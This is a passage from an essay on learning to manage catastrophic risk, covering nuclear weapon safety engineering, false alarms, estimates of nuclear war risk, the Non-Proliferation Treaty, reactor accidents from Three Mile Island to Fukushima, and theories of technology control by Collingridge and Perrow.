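An implosion bomb works by setting off a shell of explosive at many points at the same instant, which squeezes the core evenly. If a fire or a bullet sets off the shell at one point, the blast is lopsided and should tear the core apart before much of a nuclear reaction can begin. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if it reliably behaves this way. The Department of Defense requires that a detonation at one point have no more than a one in a million chance of releasing nuclear energy greater than four pounds of TNT. Not every early American design would have met this standard. At Palomares and Thule the explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion, which is what one-point safety is meant to achieve. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was an ordinary firing signal that would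 have set off the whole shell correctly.

Engineers dealt with that problem by combining strong links and weak links. A strong link is a switch that blocks the firing circuit until it receives a complicated signal that a crash or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part essential to detonation that fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the heat can damage the strong link. Designers also adopted explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, which reduces the danger of scattering plutonium as well.

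Permissive action links, or PALs, are coded locks on a weapon's arming system that guard against unauthorized use. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied soldiers had charge of some of the weapons and a single guard might have been all that could stop a rebellious officer. The Navy resisted similar controls on its submarines for decades because it feared that a crew might not receive the code in a war. Crawford (2023) notes that sealed weapons allowed such protection to be built into the bomb, whereas it had previously depended on vaults and guards. But PALs cannot prevent a mistaken launch ordered by the president.

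After Thule, American officials set the limits that still apply. The chance of a premature nuclear explosion may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The Air Force had 25 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. If each had carried a one in a million chance, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 40,000. The weapons of that time almost certainly fell far short of the standard. Nobody can test directly whether a weapon meets the standard, because that would require crashing millions of bombs. In a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022), Stevens wrote that these risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

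The United States adopted the new designs slowly. In the mid-1970s a formal safety review found that nobody could predict, for any weapon in the stockpile, how likely certain kinds of accident were to cause a nuclear explosion. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement would be enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and, in new studies, identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some changes, but those four types remained a concern. In 1990, 22 years after the new standard and 29 years after Goldsboro, a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only a little over half of the American stockpile had the improved electrical safety system.

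Even so, this is a success for iterative harm reduction. A nuclear weapons accident can be serious and still fall far short of a nuclear explosion, so engineers could examine the wreckage, work out which parts had failed and change them. They followed the same steps that make a boiler safe, but they worked in secret, so outsiders could not check the work or press for it to go faster.

### False alarms

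On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes. NORAD then built a separate centre for tests and exercises to keep them off the live system.

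That did not help in June 1980, when the screens again showed missiles, first two and then hundreds. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending other command posts messages that gave the number of missiles as zero. A faulty chip that cost less than a dollar was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning was false, and three days later it happened again. Engineers replaced the equipment, took the missile count out of the test messages and added better error checks, of a kind businesses were already using for ordinary data.

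On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. Soviet engineers revised the system and checked its readings against other satellites.

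Engineers corrected the cause of each false alarm, but the next one had a different cause. In 1995 Russian radar operators identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the flight weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Neither the United States nor Russia changed the policy that made such errors so dangerous. Both kept many missiles ready to launch within minutes because they feared losing them on the ground, so a leader had very little time to find out whether a warning was real.

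The hotline lets leaders in Washington and Moscow question each other directly, which is useful only if each side believes the other's answers. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his last offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. They used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders might misunderstand each other in a hurried conversation. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to explain what their navies were doing.

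False alarms are near misses, so people can learn from them without suffering a disaster. But they learn mostly how warning systems fail, while the decision to go to war depends on leaders, alliances and crises. Very few crises have come close to nuclear war, and they have differed so much that a correction that works in one may be useless in the next. If a crisis does end in nuclear war, recovery may be impossible.

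### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is good evidence that the yearly risk is not very high, but it does little to show whether the risk is acceptably low. If the risk of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely 80 years without nuclear war would be at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent than at the risk in that row.

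| Risk per year | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Odds in favour of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 1 to 1 |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 2 to 1 |
| 3 per cent | 9 per cent | 11 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | 0.02 per cent | about 4,200 to 1 |

Someone who thought in 1945 that an annual chance of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent was as likely as one of 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Reaching ten to one would take about 254 years without a nuclear war. The difference matters because at 1 per cent a year a nuclear war within the next 80 years is slightly more likely than not, while at 0.1 per cent the chance is about 8 per cent.

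The calculation assumes the same risk every year, but the risk obviously varied. If it was 30 per cent in 1962 and 0.05 per cent in every other year, the chance of surviving all 80 years was about 67 per cent, which fits the record better than a steady 1 per cent does. Almost all of the danger would then have come from one crisis, and we could learn almost nothing from the quiet years about how the next crisis will end.

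Another objection is that only survivors can count the years without a nuclear war. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The objection applies less to nuclear war than to some other dangers, because most nuclear wars would probably leave many people alive to record them. Some philosophers also reject the reasoning behind it. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not be alive to notice if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

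### Estimates of the risk

Since the record of survival cannot settle the matter, researchers have tried to build up the risk from smaller parts. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman considered only wars that begin with a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, of which one did. He then guessed that a crisis of this kind has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that the first use has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these together gives

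(3/50) × (1/3) × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5)

or between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Only the first two numbers come from history, and they rest on one crisis.

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of a nuclear war that starts when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They estimated how often alarms occur and how likely each one is to pass the successive checks. Their 90 per cent range for the probability of such a war was roughly 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, with the upper end 350 times the lower.

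In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on nuclear issues gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 1 per cent. These estimates average about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next century. His figure is much lower mainly because he thinks humanity would probably recover even from a full-scale nuclear war.

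These estimates cover different events, so they can't simply be averaged. Most estimates for nuclear war itself fall between a few hundredths of a per cent and a few per cent a year, which is about the range consistent with there having been no nuclear war since 1945. They agree partly because they draw on the same few incidents.

### Luck or caution

Even the people who handled the Cuban crisis disagreed about how close it came to war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred, though he thought even a very small risk of this kind was too large for comfort.

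Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. He learned decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons when his generals were recommending an invasion. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, American crews dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American military records, argued that organisations handling such weapons will keep having accidents that nobody planned for.

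Others think these incidents show that caution worked. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy declined to retaliate when a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed the best-known close calls in 2017 and argued that most were not as close as people say, because several checks remained between each incident and a war. Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that nuclear weapons make almost any leader careful. John Mueller doubts that the weapons were needed to keep the peace, because in his view the great powers had learned from two world wars not to want another.

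Neither side can show what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, but the cases differ in how much they depended on luck. Luck had little to do with the outcome in 1979, because satellites and radars contradicted the screens, as the designers of the warning system had intended. Luck clearly played a part at Goldsboro, where the last safeguard was a type of switch that had often failed. Petrov's case lies somewhere between, because his superiors wanted an officer to check the computer, but another officer might have believed it. Caution seems to explain why leaders backed away from war when they understood the danger, but it explains much less about why nothing worse happened when they did not know what was going on.

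### Forecasts that overstated the danger

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if the arms race continued, it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. The arms race did continue, but the ten years passed without such an explosion. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. There are nine today. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not.

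Experts have therefore overstated the danger more than once, and people who dismiss such warnings have a point. Snow claimed certainty and was wrong. Kennedy, however, was describing what might happen if his policy of restraint failed. Governments then did a great deal to limit the spread of the bomb, so his forecast may have helped to prevent what it described. Officials have also understated the danger. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, believed that Soviet industry was too backward to copy the bomb quickly, and in 1958 a military briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a sealed weapon "approaches zero".

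### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and almost every country has joined it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The rest promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the treaty was possible, unlike the earlier Baruch Plan, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

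The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which some people now propose as a model for AI. The agency relies on the method that Acheson's committee had rejected, as the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear plant, points out in its account of the 1946 report. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none goes missing by measuring it, sealing containers and using cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors try to detect the loss of that much before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

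This system also improved after a failure. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material and finding nothing wrong. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take dust samples. A few particles of enriched uranium in the dust can reveal what a building was used for. More than 140 countries now accept the protocol. But detecting a violation does not guarantee that it will be stopped. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

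The treaty's effect on how many countries built nuclear weapons is hard to measure, because many members did not want them anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. American alliances and pressure also helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, especially in West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

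The agency's inspections cost somewhere around 150 million euros a year, which is very little for what they do. Enforcement has cost far more. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that it had revived its nuclear programme, although the inspectors had found no evidence of this and there was no such programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the treaty. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count diplomacy and military confrontation among the "enormous" tolls of nonproliferation. They accept that it was at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a chokepoint that is hard to get around. (Plutonium will also do, but making it takes a reactor and a plant to extract it, which are hard to hide as well.)

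The treaty has done less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The United States and Russia did make deep cuts after the Cold War, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This reduced the damage a war could do, but not necessarily the chance of one, and 12,000 warheads are still enough to destroy every large city in the countries that own them. China has been enlarging its arsenal, which reached about 600 warheads by 2025. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each regularly inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed.

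## Nuclear power from the 1950s: precaution in the design, learning from accidents

A nuclear power station relies on the same physics as a nuclear weapon, but it cannot explode like one because its fuel contains too little uranium-235. Its worst failure is a large release of radioactive material, which can kill people for decades and make a district uninhabitable, but people elsewhere survive and can find out what went wrong. Engineers have therefore been able both to build in protection before any accident and to correct the design after each one.

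### Protection before the first accident

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive, so they continue to produce heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat soon falls to a few per cent of full power, but it will melt the fuel if nobody removes it. Reactor safety mostly means keeping water on the fuel and, if that fails, containing the radioactive material.

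*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) traces the second kind of protection to 1947, when an American laboratory wanted to build a reactor near Schenectady, New York, instead of in the Idaho desert. Government advisers were uneasy, so the laboratory offered to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. The Navy could not fit such a sphere into a submarine, so its engineers concentrated on preventing accidents by making parts much stronger than necessary and giving every safety function a backup.

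By the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, required both approaches. A power station needed two independent lines bringing in electricity, spare pumps, emergency cooling, and a containment building that could withstand the worst accident the AEC considered credible. Its owner needed one licence to build it and another to run it, and the reactor operators needed licences too.

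In the mid-1960s companies began ordering reactors about six times as powerful as any then running, and a melted core of that size might break through the containment building. From 1967 the AEC relied more on preventing accidents, which made regulation much harder. Before then, its engineers mainly had to show that the containment building could survive one very bad accident. Now they had to think of every way an accident could begin, and somebody could always suggest another.

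### Multiplying small chances

In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a serious accident could kill 3,400 people, and experts polled by the AEC put the chance of one happening at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that no one would ever know the exact probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) directed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces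 it back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts then multiply the probabilities along each branch of the event tree.

If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This example comes from the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), which the NRC had ordered. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that engineers can learn a lot from such a chain. In 10,000 trials, the first failure should occur about 100 times and the first two together about once, while the accident itself would have only a 1 per cent chance of occurring.

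The multiplication is wrong if the failures share a cause. Suppose each system still fails once in 100 trials, but one failure in ten comes from a fire or flood that disables all three. Then all three fail together about once in 1,000 trials, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth system of the same kind barely helps, because the fire or flood disables that one too.

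This nearly happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire among electrical cables. The cables served safety systems that were supposed to be independent, but the builders had not separated the cables as the rules required. Five and a half hours later, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves they needed to keep the pressure down. The only pump still supplying water could not supply enough, but they repaired the valves in time.

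Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most melts to kill nobody. For 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure only that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error, partly because of poor data and failures with shared causes. The study hardly considered fire, for instance, as a way for an accident to begin. They also objected to its analysis of Browns Ferry, which treated the moment when the last four valves failed as random, although the valves had run out of compressed air. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles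 on one tank of petrol has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next.

The electricity industry's researchers defended the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the estimate was probably too pessimistic and, if it was too optimistic, was off by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had made a useful finding, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Two months later, a combination of all three melted part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania.

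### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 maintenance workers at Three Mile Island accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling loop. The reactor shut down as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, but the valve stuck open. The instruments led the operators to think it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off because they believed the reactor was too full. They did not realize for more than two hours that water was escaping. Later inspections showed that about half the core had melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material.

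Residents within 50 miles received, on average, less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural sources. A presidential commission expected a negligible effect on health, with probably no more than one extra cancer death. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues reported more cancer downwind and suspected that the official dose estimates were too low. Most other researchers have not found a convincing link.

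The accident should not have been a surprise. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. People had detected and understood the fault, but the last step, getting other plants to adopt the correction, failed.

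Much of the response therefore concerned people and information. Operators now train on simulators that copy their own control room, and their emergency instructions tell them how to respond to instrument readings even if they don't know the cause. The NRC set up an office to study incident reports from all plants and required better evacuation plans. Proposals to strengthen containment, such as adding a structure to catch a melted core, met much more resistance. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in plants this complex, but the companies that ran the plants believed they could do better.

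In December 1979 those companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO circulates lessons from incidents and shows the grades to the heads of all the companies. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the companies "hostages of each other" because a serious accident at one plant could close them all.

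American plants improved. In 1980 they produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90 per cent. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC's rules and the operators' training changed at the same time. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety held steady or improved at plants that utilities sold to companies with a stronger incentive to keep them running.

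INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak freely, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its work. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, has also complained that risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than plants have recorded.

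### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A small experimental reactor in Idaho partly melted in 1955, and American designers concluded from this that a reactor's chain reaction should slow down by itself as power rises. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists this rule among several that came out of accidents. Soviet designers did not follow it in the reactors at Chernobyl, where water turning to steam sped up the reaction when the reactors ran at low power.

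On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing a backup source of power for its pumps. They had switched off some of the safety systems and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went back in, but their graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction. The power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no American-style containment building. Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at another plant in 1983, but had neither fixed it nor properly warned the operators.

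About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. A United Nations scientific committee attributes roughly 5,000 later cases of thyroid cancer to it, mainly in people who had drunk contaminated milk as children. Few of those cases have been fatal. Estimates of the eventual death toll vary widely. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace's estimate that year was 93,000.

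These estimates depend on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. A tiny extra risk to hundreds of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths, but nobody can find them by counting, because about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point (WXXI News, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026) and a very small increase does not show up against so many cases.

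Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type and made them shut down faster. In 1989 nuclear operators around the world founded an association that conducts inspections like INPO's.

At Fukushima in Japan, a single tsunami disabled all the backups. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The running reactors shut down correctly, and diesel generators kept the cooling going. Less than an hour later the tsunami, about 14 metres high, flooded the generators and the electrical equipment. Without cooling, three cores melted over the next few days. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave more than 15 metres high was possible, and the company had asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

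Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. The Japanese government has accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer was linked to his radiation exposure, and the UN's scientific committee does not expect a detectable rise in cancer among residents. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model to estimate about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

The evacuation killed many more people than the radiation. Fukushima prefecture attributes about 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and other hardships after the disaster. Most of the dead were old people, some of whom had to leave hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry. Some of these deaths resulted from the earthquake and tsunami, and staying would have exposed people to more radiation. Even so, an overcautious evacuation can be more dangerous than the radiation.

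Afterwards Japan created a more independent regulator, and plants in many countries bought portable pumps and generators, which they store away from the reactors. Designers have also put more effort into reactors that can remove decay heat for a long time without electricity.

### Counting melted cores

Power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At the rate estimated in 1975, one would expect about one core melt in that time. The actual number depends on whether Fukushima is counted as one accident or three.

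| Fukushima counted as | Severe accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8 per cent |
| Three melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4 per cent |

The 1975 estimate looks too low, though still possible, if Fukushima counts as one event, and almost impossible if it counts as three. But the last column assumes that accidents are independent, and the same wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Three is the right count for working out how many cores melt, but one is better for judging how often such disasters begin. An estimate for single reactors also doesn't account for the danger of putting several on the same coast.

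The comparison is not quite fair to Rasmussen's team either, since they studied only American reactors of the 1970s. Those reactors and their American successors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate the team estimated, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22 per cent, so the American record is only weak evidence against their estimate.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) makes a similar comparison. It counts three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, where even a more pessimistic rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years would give about one. With so few accidents, a single new one can change the estimated risk greatly. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used a statistical model that gives more weight to recent years, and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk for the following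 year tenfold.

Because meltdowns are rare, Wheatley and colleagues studied 174 accidents of all sizes, at sites from mines to power stations, and estimated the cost of each, including 6 million dollars for every death. Accidents costing at least 20 million dollars became much less frequent per reactor between the 1970s and the late 1980s, and the rate has changed little since. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of accidents above that threshold fell from 283 million to 77 million dollars, but the worst accidents became far more expensive. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174. This suggests that the industry learned more about preventing ordinary accidents than about preventing extreme ones.

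Specialists in risk assessment reply that their calculations often cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so it is wrong to compare them with a record that includes tsunamis. Others argue that past accidents are a poor guide because plants change after each one. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns. In 2015 their model gave a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None seems to have happened, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast of 50 per cent.

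### The price of precaution

By any of these counts, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. At that rate, producing the same amount from coal would have killed about 2.5 million people. Greenpeace's figure for Chernobyl is less than 4 per cent of that.

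Strict precaution may have kept the death toll low. The best evidence is that the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in almost all the radioactive material when about half the core melted, while Chernobyl had no such building and its fallout reached much of Europe. The comparison is imperfect because the explosion at Chernobyl was violent enough that an American containment building might have failed. The harm also goes beyond deaths, since Chernobyl forced about 350,000 people from their homes and Fukushima more than 150,000.

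On the other reading, precaution made a comparatively safe source of energy so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and more people died. Morone and Woodhouse cite government studies in which the labour needed to build a reactor rose from about 3.5 hours per kilowatt for plants due in the early 1970s to an expected 13 to 18 hours for those due in the mid-1980s. The increase was partly due to the NRC changing the requirements repeatedly, even for reactors already under construction.

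Closing nuclear plants can harm people's health when coal replaces them. In 1985 safety problems closed Browns Ferry and another plant in the Tennessee Valley. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants made up for nearly all the lost electricity, and that babies born where pollution rose most weighed about 130 grams less on average. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

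Regulation was only one reason American utilities stopped building reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, and interest rates rose. Utilities were cancelling orders well before the Three Mile Island accident. A 2020 MIT study found that safety rules, less productive labour and poor site management each explained part of the rise in construction costs.

The low death toll also cannot show that the precautions were unnecessary, because they were in place at the time. The case against precaution is weak for containment, which has worked in a real accident, and strongest for the changes the NRC demanded in the 1970s, when it had no agreed standard for how safe a reactor needed to be.

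This dispute is now about American licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order said the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones have entered service since. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power data centres for AI.

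In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. It would keep the main limits of 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared the old rule to a road with a speed limit of 55 and a second law requiring people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. When the NRC first announced the proposal, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that it would allow higher exposures for workers and the public just to save the industry money, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). The president's order had also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The NRC kept the model after finding no scientific support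 for a dose below which radiation is certainly safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains.

The NRC has lost many experienced staff while taking on this work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

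A new route to a licence, approved in March 2026, also relies more on probabilistic risk assessment. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, writes that the new route makes these calculations central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies. In an earlier study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had urged caution about estimated rates of core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year, because analysts may have missed some causes. That warning applies even more to new kinds of reactor, which have very little operating experience to check the calculations against.

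## Theories of learning by trial and error, 1979 to today

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to defend his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that the accident did not refute him, because it showed only that risk is part of life. Over the next decade he and several other scholars, most of them thinking about nuclear power, tried to explain when people can make a technology safe by trial and error.

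### Collingridge: learning too late

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the dilemma now named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people don't know enough to control a technology, because the harm depends on what companies build with it and how customers arrange their lives around those products. Later they no longer have the power to control it. In 1923, for example, General Motors could still have chosen a petrol additive other than lead, but by the 1960s manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around lead.

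Collingridge thought control was possible. Since nobody can foresee the harm, he advised people to prefer technologies they can change cheaply after discovering a mistake. On this advice, a country unsure how much electricity it will need should build many small power stations instead of a few huge ones that take ten years to finish.

The main objection is that people often understand the harm from a new technology quite early, because it burns or emits familiar materials. In its strongest form, the dilemma implies that control is impossible, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites decades of success against pollution as evidence that control is possible. The article also describes another way control can fail, which the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters identified in 1993. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can catch without destroying the stock, so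 the people who profit from fishing press officials to accept the most optimistic estimate. The uncertainty gives officials a reason not to act even though they have the power to act in time.

### Perrow: accidents that nobody foresaw

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one failure leads to the next before anybody can work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what can go wrong. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small failures will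 eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

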